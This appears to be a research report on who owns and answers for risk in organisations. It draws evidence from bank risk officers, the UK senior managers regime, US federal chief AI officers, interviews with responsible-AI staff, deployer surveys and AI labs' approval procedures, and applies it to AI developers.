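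The surviving posts also moved down the hierarchy. The share reporting to the chief executive fell from 33% to 14%, and more now report to the legal department. The work was already shifting towards compliance. In a survey by Weinreb Group (2025), nearly 90% of sustainability chiefs were spending more time on regulatory compliance than two years before. Reporting to the legal department could give an officer more influence over decisions that carry legal risk, but it could also narrow her job to making sure the company's reports are correct.

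Weinreb Group argues that sustainability work is spreading through companies rather than disappearing, which would be the better kind of absorption. In its 2026 survey, 42% of sustainability chiefs said the number of people doing such work outside their own team had grown, while 13% said it had fallen. Most said their budgets had held steady or increased. Asked what they needed to succeed, they most often named the ability to influence people without having authority over them, so the extra staff in other teams may not do what the sustainability chief wants.

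The survey is weakest on the companies that matter here, those that closed their sustainability office and stopped the work. Only 69 people answered it, and all of them still had the post, so these companies would not appear in the results. The count also goes by title, so it may record a renamed post as closed.

Researchers could eventually determine how closing the sustainability chief's post affects polluting companies by comparing their toxic emissions before and after the closure, since these companies must report emissions whether or not they have a sustainability chief. Outsiders have no comparable series of figures for an AI developer that reassigns its head of safety's duties.

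## Legal mandates: what happened when the law required a post or a named person

Most companies in the studies so far chose whether to have a risk, sustainability or diversity officer, so the results may reflect their reasons for that choice. A legal mandate removes much of this problem. When a law forces a bank to create a post it had not wanted, the bank's attitude to risk no longer explains the appointment. Researchers can then compare that bank with others whose arrangements the law did not change.

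Such a comparison is limited to companies that were reluctant to appoint a risk officer. A bank without one may have had good reasons, and a post that does little there might do more elsewhere. But reluctant companies should matter most to anyone proposing a mandatory risk officer for AI developers, because willing companies would appoint one without a law.

### Banks that had to appoint someone

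After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. In rules proposed in 2011 and completed in 2014, the Federal Reserve also required banks with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer, who had to report to both the chief executive and the committee. An independent director had to chair the committee, which had to meet at least once a quarter and include an expert in managing risk. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

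*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, covers 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Its main measure of risk is volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns. It also uses a bank's derivatives holdings, its estimated chance of defaulting within a year, and Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of tail risk.

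The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change at banks that the mandate forced to act with the change at banks that were subject to it but already complied. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the mandate's effect, because markets calmed after the crisis and other parts of the Act also restrained banks. Of the 52 banks in the main comparison for committees, 14 had no risk committee when the Act passed and 38 did.

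Average volatility at the 14 banks fell from 2.6% before they had to set up a committee to 1.7% afterwards. At the 38 banks that already had one, it fell from 2.9% to 1.6%. If the forced committees had reduced risk, volatility should have fallen more at the 14 banks than at the others, but it fell slightly less. Adjusting for size, profits and other characteristics shrank the gap to about 0.1 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

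The evidence that requiring banks to appoint a chief risk officer made them more volatile is weak. Only four banks had to appoint one, because the other 19 above the $50 billion line already had one. Those four ended up with volatility about 0.4 points higher than the comparison implied, an increase of 23% relative to the typical bank. But the crisis had hit the other 19 harder, so their risk had further to fall afterwards, which probably made the four look worse than they were. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the increase disappeared.

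They also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, a method called regression discontinuity. A bank with $9 billion in assets is much like one with $11 billion, but only the larger one needed a risk committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at the line, and it didn't. This comparison was weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had to include banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets and still had only about 70 annual observations. They could not make the comparison for chief risk officers, because only three suitable banks were near the $50 billion line.

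One result did favour the committees. At banks that had to add a committee that met the rules the researchers could check, the estimated chance of default fell by about 0.2 percentage points more than elsewhere, a large drop given that the typical chance was 0.4%. Balasubramanyan and colleagues discount this result because, they write, it disappears when the crisis years are excluded. But their table still shows a clear fall for banks that had to add a committee of any kind. The fall did not appear in the comparison around the $10 billion line, however, so this evidence raises some doubt about the overall result but is not strong enough to rely on.

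The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis, which they report in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the versions and significantly higher in 14%, with no clear change in the other 83%. The 3% is about what chance would produce if the committees and officers had no effect on risk. The 14% is more than chance would suggest, but the 120 versions reuse the same few banks, so they are not 120 separate pieces of evidence.

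### Did the banks comply only on paper?

The simplest explanation for the null result is that the banks filled the posts without giving the officers any power. Balasubramanyan and colleagues raise this possibility but wonder how likely it is, given how closely supervisors watch banks. Their data don't distinguish powerful officers from powerless ones. They counted a bank as having a risk officer if an executive's title contained the word "risk", and they could not tell from public filings whether that person reported to the people the rules specified or knew how to assess the bank's risks.

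Some of the four banks may have done little more than give a new title to the person who already did the work, in which case the law could hardly have changed their risk. This study did not count a chief credit officer as a risk officer, but under Ellul and Yerramilli's broader definition, every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, two years before the Act.

The average bank used the word "risk" about 170 times in its annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. This change may have been cosmetic, but the mandate does not appear to have caused it, because banks that had to add a committee did not increase their use of the word significantly more than other banks did.

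Another explanation is that the banks complied in earnest, but that taking less risk was not always right. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) argues that a board working for its shareholders wants enough risk to make money, and that better information may persuade it to take more. Large and complicated banks had often set up committees before the Act, because a full board meeting has no time to examine complex risk figures. Banks that mostly made ordinary loans had less need for a committee and got little from a compulsory one. The paper also tested whether the banks without committees had entrenched managers who were avoiding scrutiny, and found no evidence that they did.

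*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* also draws on interviews with the chairs of 14 risk committees. The chairs considered direct access to the leaders of the risk management team important, and said regulators' demands took up much of their time. The published version describes the committees as active monitors rather than rubber stamps, though this comes from the people who ran them. It also reports that risk did not fall at banks forced to add a committee, while banks that had added one voluntarily were less risky, especially if their committees had more expertise. The 2022 version had found no sign of lower risk at banks with committees, so the finding about voluntary committees is less certain than the one about mandated committees.

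If Stulz and colleagues are right, the committees may have served shareholders well but failed to do what Congress wanted, which was to protect everyone else from risks shareholders were willing to take. A risk officer required by law at an AI developer could fail outsiders in the same way.

The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit of the size Ellul and Yerramilli found. The study is fairly good evidence that compulsory committees had no large effect on the volatility of banks' shares, but it is very little evidence about compulsory chief risk officers, because that requirement affected only four banks. Before the rules took effect, Robert Burns, an official at the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, told Bank Director that a committee and a risk officer would by themselves "do very little to convince me" that a bank's oversight was adequate.

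### Britain names the manager already in charge

After the same crisis, Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes financial firms write down which manager is responsible for what rather than add a specialist. The FCA runs it with the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

*The Senior Managers Regime and AI*, a guide from the software company Curvestone AI, describes how the regime works. The firm assigns its most senior functions to named people, whom the regulator approves. Each person has a statement setting out what she is responsible for. She must take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking the rules in her area and must follow general rules of conduct.

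Suppose a bank's new AI tool for programmers deletes some customer records. The deletion alone doesn't put the manager in charge of technology in breach of her duty. Whether she is in breach depends largely on what she knew and did beforehand. She has a good defence if she asked for tests, read the results, limited what the tool could do without approval and acted on warnings, but a poor one if she relied only on the vendor's assurance that the tool was safe.

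Regulators have taken few cases against individual senior managers, but one involved a manager in much the same position as someone who deploys another company's AI model. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised its supplier. He had not built the system, but he was responsible for checking that the people who had were ready.

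The small number of cases could mean that the threat of a fine makes managers careful enough to avoid one, or that regulators find it too difficult to prove that a particular person's steps were unreasonable. Official evaluations don't settle this, because they rely mainly on opinions. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed thought that it had improved behaviour, though firms have a reason to give their regulator favourable answers. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, a response to a public consultation, also summarises respondents' views on how effective the regime is and where it should be less burdensome. Nobody has shown, as the Cleveland researchers tried to do for American banks, how the regime affected the amount of risk firms take.

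### No senior manager for AI

The two British regulators considered whether firms should have to appoint a senior manager dedicated to AI. According to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, an article by the consultancy FD Capital, firms objected that existing arrangements already covered the risks, and the regulators agreed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators kept this position when a parliamentary committee questioned them.

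Responsibility for AI therefore falls on people who already have other jobs. The head of operations normally answers for a firm's technology, and the chief risk officer for its risk controls. Other senior managers answer for the AI used in their own areas. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* adds that, in the FCA's view, the duty to take reasonable steps covers AI at smaller firms too.

This can make three people responsible for one system. If a bank uses an AI model to refuse loans, the head of operations, the chief risk officer and the head of lending could each expect one of the others to notice that it treats some applicants unfairly. Their statements of responsibilities can prevent this if they divide the work precisely. For example, the head of operations might be responsible for whether the model works as the vendor promised, the chief risk officer for whether anyone tests it for bias,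 and the head of lending for the decision to use it at all. If all three statements just mention "technology risk", the bank still has the problem of many hands, because each person can still assume that another will check for bias.

Some firms object that managers should not have to answer for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA thinks it reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of them, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The objection has some merit for deployers, but the regime also gives managers a reason to restrict or reject systems they can't answer for.

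In 2026 the details were still unsettled. Aveni, a software vendor, complains that firms are already responsible for AI but won't learn what that requires of them until the FCA issues guidance at the end of the year.

Meanwhile, the regime is becoming lighter. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) made a first round of changes in April, including to the statements of responsibilities. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes further proposals that would let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of waiting for approval. This should do little harm to accountability, because the people appointed would still have the same duties. An article on Mondaq reports that the government also wants to remove the requirements for statements of responsibilities from legislation, which could matter more. The regulators could keep similar requirements in their own rules, but if they let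 the statements become vague, it would be harder to show which manager should have acted.

### America's chief AI officers

A memo from the White House budget office, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), gave each US federal agency 60 days to designate a chief AI officer. The same officer had to manage the risks of the agency's AI and promote its use, including by telling the public about its benefits.

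Agencies could give the title to someone who already had another job. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun et al., 2025) found that 80 of 266 agencies had publicly named an officer by October 2024, including 33 of the 35 largest. Of those 80 officers, 71 (89%) held another post, most commonly chief information officer, the person who runs an agency's computer systems. An officer in that position may have to check the risks of systems she chose herself.

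Wang and colleagues interviewed officers who gave sensible reasons for combining the jobs. A small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post, and an insider already knows the systems and the people. But officers at larger agencies saw advantages in a full-time post, partly because questions from Congress and journalists took up so much time. One interviewee thought the government's council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI.

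Few of the posts came with much money. About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request funds for AI in their 2025 budgets. The Defense Department asked for $435 million, but the other agencies that made requests asked for an average of $270,000 for the officer's staff and operations, perhaps enough to employ one or two senior people.

The mandate produced plans, but few explained how their safeguards for generative AI worked. Of the 35 largest agencies, 86% published a plan for complying with the memo or a statement that they did not use AI, whereas only 12% of agencies had published the plans that an earlier order required. Among 42 agencies with plans, 14 reported safeguards for generative AI, and nine explained how they worked.

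### What the 2025 rules changed

The Trump administration kept the post but changed its purpose. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also moved some decisions away from them.

Suppose an agency wants to use AI to decide which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, which is on the government's list of uses it presumes to be risky. Under the 2024 rules, only the chief AI officer could decide that the system was harmless enough to be exempt from the required safeguards. Under the 2025 rules, another suitable official can decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing, who can overrule the decision. If the system does need safeguards, an official at the "lowest appropriate level" accepts the remaining risk. Vought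 encourages agencies to choose someone who is accountable for the programme's results, such as the manager of the benefits office.

Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard, and she must approve any pilot project that goes ahead without the full set. She keeps a central list of the riskier uses, oversees compliance with the rules, and sets up an independent review before anyone accepts the risk.

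On paper, this is close to the division that Campos and colleagues recommend between risk owners and a chief risk officer, and it improves on the 2024 rules in some ways. But the chief AI officer's other duties undermine it. She may waive a safeguard if it would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and the same memo makes her responsible for promoting AI. An officer whose success depends on how much AI the agency adopts will probably waive safeguards more readily. The official at the "lowest appropriate level" could also be too junior to refuse.

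The new rules also leave each agency to design more of its own safeguards. FAS, a science policy organisation, warns that poorly funded agencies may struggle to match the safeguards of richer ones, even when their tools affect people on low incomes the most.

Combining posts has remained common. In July 2026, GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reported overlapping senior technology posts in at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments. Taka Ariga, who had held three titles at the same time in the government's personnel office, said the arrangement could speed up decisions. But he found that "while responsibilities multiplied, time did not", and warned that without authority and support, titles could exist "more for optics".

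Some departments may have no chief AI officer. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* could not identify one at four of the 15 departments in October 2026, and another four had only acting officers. The four posts may still have been filled. At the Department of Homeland Security, for instance, a new acting chief information officer had replaced someone who was also chief AI officer, and it was unclear whether he had taken on the AI role too. But a member of the public is unlikely to find out who is accountable if a trade publication that specialises in government technology can't.

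So far, auditors have mostly checked whether agencies carried out instructions. Wang and colleagues note that the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies had fully implemented 13 requirements on AI management and hiring that were due by March 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the GAO examined how agencies buy AI and told them to collect and apply lessons from earlier purchases. It also reported that agencies' use of AI had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, which would stretch a part-time officer further.

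A more useful audit would measure how often a chief AI officer changed or stopped a use of AI. Some of the evidence should be public, because the rules require agencies to publish, where the law allows, a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. They must do the same for each decision that a use presumed risky is not risky. An auditor could compare these summaries with the independent reviews to see whether anybody took an objection seriously.

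### A new specialist or the existing decision-maker

A company or agency can satisfy any of these mandates without changing much, but some make it easier than others.

| Mandate | Who has to answer | How to comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| American rules for large banks | A chief risk officer | Put "risk" in an existing executive's title |
| British regime for financial firms | The manager already in charge of each area | Write statements too vague to use against anyone |
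| US agency rules, 2024 | A chief AI officer | Give the title to a busy official with no extra staff |
| US agency rules, 2025 | The official who accepts each risk, with a chief AI officer overseeing | Choose an official too junior to refuse |

A clear advantage of naming the existing decision-maker is that she already has the power to stop the launch, so the law doesn't depend on the company giving power to a newcomer. Naming her should also discourage licensing, by reminding her that the risk is hers. This is a prediction, because none of the evaluations measured whether managers became more careful.

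However, naming a manager as responsible doesn't give her any knowledge of AI. A head of product who must take reasonable steps to prevent misuse still needs somebody to test the filters and explain the results, and she may prefer an adviser who tells her what she hopes to hear. A legally required specialist can supply that knowledge if the company hires someone who has it and gives them enough time for the work. The federal agencies often didn't hire a new expert for the post or make it a full-time job.

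The British regime also allowed the PRA to fine TSB's former chief information officer personally. The American agency rules have no such penalty, and the memos rely on agencies to publish plans and report to the White House. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' terms, an official who accepts a risk under the 2025 rules has answerability, but it is less clear that she faces any consequences.

For AI developers, the British model seems the better starting point, though the case for it rests more on reasoning than on measured results. The EU's code already follows part of that model with its executive risk owners. A law could require a developer to name the person who decides on each launch, and to have a specialist outside her chain of command give her a written assessment first. Such a law would be hard to evaluate the way the Cleveland researchers evaluated Dodd-Frank, because there are even fewer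 leading AI developers than large banks. A regulator could make this easier by collecting assessments and launch decisions for a year before the duty takes effect, for comparison with later ones.

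## Interviews and surveys: what responsible-AI staff and deployers report

AI developers publish too little for outsiders to measure what a risk officer achieves, so researchers have mostly asked the staff who do this sort of work. The industry calls it "responsible AI", which covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. The interviews deal mainly with biased or otherwise harmful products, not with severe misuse such as AI-written malware, but the interviewees worked under launch pressure similar to what a head of safety would face.

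### The early interviews

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with offices in California. Most led teams and had some responsibility for ethics. The researchers call them "ethics owners", which in company jargon means that they get ethics built into other people's work but don't bear sole responsibility for it, so they weren't risk owners. Interviewees were unsure where in the hierarchy they belonged. Some companies could have placed them under the chief technology officer, others under the chief lawyer or the head of product.

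For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch.

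*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, so the interviews also give a limited view of how colleagues saw the ethics staff.

None of these groups is a random sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may be more eager to talk, but those with the worst stories may have signed agreements that stop them. Interviews can also miss successes because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

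### Persuasion instead of authority

Ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly. Engineers said they were happy to help, and some interviewees were pleasantly surprised by how much interest colleagues showed. But Ali and colleagues report that ethics staff lacked the authority to require changes before a launch, as well as money, personnel and a formal review early in a product's development.

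They made up for this with diplomacy. One interviewee found out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting his results. Another almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and offered instead to help engineers make a better product.

That approach works well when safety and quality coincide. In the malware case, a head of product would welcome a filter that stops more criminals and annoys fewer ordinary customers, but she would be much less pleased to hear that the launch must wait three weeks. An intern in Ali's study worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw anyone find evidence that strong. A senior research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that when employees see a process as a pointless obstacle, "people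 literally won't do it, because they don't have to."

People who already have status also find it easier to persuade others. Several of Rakova's interviewees thought their own seniority was why others listened to their concerns. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team saw ethical problems but had trouble getting managers to discuss them with the team. The same warning about the malware filters might therefore delay a launch if it came from a well-known researcher but have no effect if it came from the junior tester who found the problem.

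After the interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto AI systems, and wanted no other consideration to override that veto. This goes much further than giving one risk officer a veto. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about the subject, and a company that gave so many people a veto might launch very little, but the proposal shows that they expected little from advice alone.

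Staff without authority could still be blamed when things went wrong. One of Ali's interviewees had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and have to tell the team to cancel it. He felt unprotected, and thought companies were putting this pressure on people too junior to make such decisions. Many interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and pointed to the researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Metcalf and colleagues use the term "liability sponges" for employees who take the blame when a company relies on individual judgement and something goes wrong.

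### Launch dates, targets and reorganisations

Product managers controlled the time and money that ethics work needed. If a team had trained its model on a flawed dataset, ethics staff sometimes had to ask the product team to pay for a new dataset from its own budget. Company leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that nobody opposed her suggestions, but that teams said they had no time for them before the launch.

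Late reviews made this worse. Teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model, when changes were expensive or impossible. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because the product team could still change direction without missing its deadline. So a right to be consulted is much less useful if the product team chooses when to consult them.

Ethics owners told Metcalf and colleagues that employees were rewarded for revenue, launches and clicks. The ethics owners kept discussing how to include some measure of ethics in annual performance reviews, but a measure was hard to find. When one of Ali's interviewees recommended tools that compare how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers asked him what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

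An engineer's request for a number is reasonable, though it may also be a way to avoid making a judgement. The go/no-go rules that Campos and colleagues recommend need thresholds. If a safety specialist can't say what result would stop a launch, the decision is left to whoever is responsible for the launch date.

Frequent reorganisations then undid much of what the specialists had built. The intern who looked for evidence of harm had three bosses in three months, and he could not find out which projects earlier teams had tried or what they had learned. Interviewees also lost contact with colleagues they relied on. If an officer's influence rests on personal relationships, a reorganisation can destroy it even if her title stays the same and nobody intends to weaken safety. A written right to see test results and to object before a launch is more likely to survive a reorganisation.

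### Do colleagues leave it to the specialist?

Ali's interviews contain the most direct sign so far that people at technology companies hand their responsibility to a specialist. Some product staff treated ethical concerns as "somebody else's problem" and tried to pass all the work to the ethics staff, even when the product team was the one that understood the model. This is close to what Pernell and her colleagues inferred about traders at banks. (Metcalf and colleagues had already cited the bank study as a warning that ethics procedures can backfire.)

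These accounts are still weak evidence that the specialists made product staff careless. They come from the specialists themselves, and they don't show how product staff behaved before the company had an ethics team. Some staff may have always ignored the problem and only found a new excuse.

One of the four interviews with people outside ethics work suggests a different problem. The interviewee was a director at a large technology company, and nearly everything he oversaw required automation. He had never felt a need to consult the company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and launches went through review. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, yet academics had publicly criticised his part of it several times for racially biased algorithms. He behaved as if the fairness team did not exist, so its oversight was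 not what made him relax. That looks more like decoupling than licensing, and telling him that he owned the risk might not help much, because he already believed he had it under control.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) calls people like him "non-champions", meaning employees who run into these concerns in their everyday work but don't want to lead on them. It notes that researchers have concentrated on champions, and that what helps champions may not work on anyone else. Licensing is a theory about non-champions, so more interviews with ethics staff would do little to test it.

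### What has changed by 2025

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 studies published up to August 2025 and is the best guide to later interviews. Responsible-AI work has become more professional. In studies from before 2023, it usually depended on individual enthusiasts, but later studies describe dedicated engineers, designers and policy analysts, along with oversight boards with members from several departments. Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, and they reported that their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Some employees' performance targets now include good documentation of how their models behave, which is roughly what the ethics owners of 2019 were asking for.

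The priority that companies give responsible-AI work has changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies rank it below other AI development. That total includes old papers, so it can't show a trend, but studies from 2024 and 2025 report the same problem. Leaders often push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Fairness specialists in a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues had their own established testing procedures but still named unreasonable deadlines as a main obstacle. Researchers have also found that some specialists work beyond their formal roles to keep the effort going, and burn out. Start-ups do worse than large companies because they are struggling to survive and usually have no dedicated team.

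Companies therefore seem to have added specialists faster than they have given them power. This fits the bank studies, in which having a risk officer mattered less than the officer's standing and the board's support.

Outside demand sometimes helps responsible-AI staff make their case. In a 2025 study by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support inside companies once customers showed they wanted it. Specialists also use current and expected laws to argue for staff and money. But regulation can produce empty procedures. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. This matches the gap between formal rules and actual practice that Meyer and Rowan described.

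Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well, but their employer has an interest in the subject. A more important limitation is that 106 of the reviewed studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers have therefore learned very little about whether these jobs prevent harm, though they have learned a lot about how the jobs feel to the people doing them.

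### Who answers for AI at companies that use it

Most deployers have no team of AI specialists to interview, so evidence about them comes largely from surveys. ISACA, a professional association for IT security, audit and governance workers, asked respondents who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error in their organisation. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* reports a sample of more than 3,400 people worldwide.

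In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 28% of respondents whose organisations use AI said their chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, according to Board Agenda. This result doesn't confirm the other 28% figure, because a chief executive can oversee the rules for AI while another manager answers for a particular system.

IBM, which sells software for managing AI, surveyed chief information and technology officers. Two-thirds said they were being held accountable for AI systems they did not fully control, according to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026).

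| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, 2026 | IT security, audit and governance staff | Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm | Board or executives 28%, technology chief 18%, security chief 13%, don't know 20% |
| McKinsey, 2025, as reported by Board Agenda | 1,491 people in 101 nations | Who oversees AI governance | Chief executive 28% |
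| IBM, 2026, as reported by *Final Authority in AI Governance* | Chief information and technology officers | Whether they are accountable for AI they do not fully control | Two-thirds yes |

Part of the gap between 18% and two-thirds comes from the wording of the questions, because several people can be accountable for a system but ISACA asked who was *ultimately* responsible. The respondents' jobs probably explain some of the rest. A technology chief knows that the chief executive will call her when an AI system fails, while an auditor may assume that the board will take the blame. If both accurately describe what they see, the company has not told its staff who owns the risk.

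Attitudes to AI also differ by job. An article in The Information describes top managers and technology leaders as the most enthusiastic, finance and legal staff as cautious, and risk staff as pragmatic. A board that wants to know whether its company uses AI safely should therefore ask more than one of these groups.

Answers also vary by region. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that half of ISACA's respondents in Oceania named the board and executives. Another ISACA article, apparently about Europe, puts the figure at 38%, and again 20% did not know. Different laws or a different mix of respondents could explain the gap.

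ISACA's "board/executives" category combines the people who should oversee a risk with those who may own it, so even the most popular answer doesn't identify anyone who could stop a system. If a bank's AI tool starts deleting customer records, its staff first need to know who can switch it off. When the same poll asked how quickly respondents could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour.

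Advisory firms report similar uncertainty among executives, though they also sell services to address it. Grant Thornton found that 78% of business executives lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. That figure may include many who were fairly confident, and 90 days is a short time to prepare for an audit that most companies have never had.

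### Whether a clear owner improves controls

McKinsey's 2026 survey on trust in AI is more encouraging. It covered roughly 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026 and scored the maturity of their responsible-AI practices, according to Oriserve's *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*. Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6, and those without one averaged 1.8, State of AI reports. This 0.8 gap is more than twice the 0.3 rise in the average score over the previous year.

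The survey can't show that any company could gain 0.8 points by naming an owner. *The New Priority of the Agentic Age*, an article by the AI vendor CBOT, suggests this when it attributes the gap to "a single organizational decision". But a company that takes AI risk seriously is likely to appoint an owner and also to write policies, test its systems and train its staff, and a rich company can more easily afford all of these. State of AI makes the same objection to the survey's financial results, since profitable companies have more money to spend on governance.

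The comparison is also partly circular, because the survey's maturity score includes governance, and good governance normally includes having someone in charge. Naming an owner may therefore raise the score even if nothing else changes.

McKinsey also defines an owner broadly, counting internal audit and ethics teams as well as specialist AI governance roles. An internal auditor who owned an AI risk would have to check her own decisions, and an ethics team may have no power over a launch. The result is therefore some evidence that organised companies put somebody in charge of responsible AI, but it doesn't show whether that should be a specialist or the manager who decides to use the system.

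Maturity also differs from safety. A better study would follow the same companies before and after they named an owner, as Kalev and colleagues did with diversity staff, and count how often an AI system harmed someone or a manager restricted its use. Until someone does this, deployers have good practical reasons to name an owner but no measured estimate of the benefit.

### What experts recommended for AI labs

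In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts what AI labs should do. Of the 51 who replied, about half worked at labs. Large majorities supported all three of the structures most relevant here (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023).

| The lab should have | Agree | Disagree | Neither | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
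| A chief risk officer | 30 of 38 (79%) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A risk committee on the board | 30 of 37 (81%) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| An internal audit team | 44 of 51 (86%) | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The survey shows which practices a group of informed people thought sensible, but not whether those practices work. Average support across the 50 listed practices was 85%, and only 4.5% of all answers expressed disagreement. Support for risk officers and board committees was therefore slightly below average. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording made agreement easier, and they did not ask respondents for their reasons.

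The survey described the risk officer as "a senior executive who is responsible for risk management". Someone could agree with that wording whether they wanted her to own every AI risk or, like Campos and colleagues, wanted her to own none. The statement didn't specify a veto or a reporting line.

Many respondents also seem to have known more about AI than about corporate risk management. A quarter said they didn't know whether labs should adopt a company-wide risk management framework, the highest share of such answers for any item. The researchers attribute this partly to their wording. They had also chosen people with a record in AI safety and governance, and they suggest that future surveys include specialists in organisations and in other dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

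Lab employees rated internal audit lower on average than academics did, at 1.1 compared with 1.7 on a scale from −2 to 2, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant. Reluctance to have their own employer audited could explain a lower rating, though lab employees agreed with the survey's proposals as a whole more than other respondents did.

Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence in 2023 that any lab had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team. Their survey also left open who should own each risk, and developers had done little to settle this by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks on how clearly they assigned risk ownership. Nine scored 25% or less, and only Microsoft's explicitly designated risk owners.

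## Company documents: who is written down as deciding at AI labs

If a safety framework doesn't name risk owners but does name who approves a launch, the approver is the risk owner in practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the company's approval procedure in enough detail to follow step by step. This version took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

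### From the test results to the signature

Under its policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, the precautions it has taken, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a chemical weapon, a danger the policy covers. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risk and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders to comment. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on what Anthropic will train or release. They then send their decision, the report and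 the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors.

The board usually learns of the decision afterwards. It does receive employees' criticism of the draft, which makes it harder for the chief executive to pass on only the favourable side. Anthropic once expected its board to approve tests in advance, but dropped the idea in October 2024 because the most accurate tests changed too often.

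The policy seems to let either signatory refuse, since the officer's duties include approving decisions about developing and deploying models. It has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and no rules on who appoints the officer, who can dismiss her, or whom she reports to. If the chief executive can replace her, her veto is weaker than the policy suggests.

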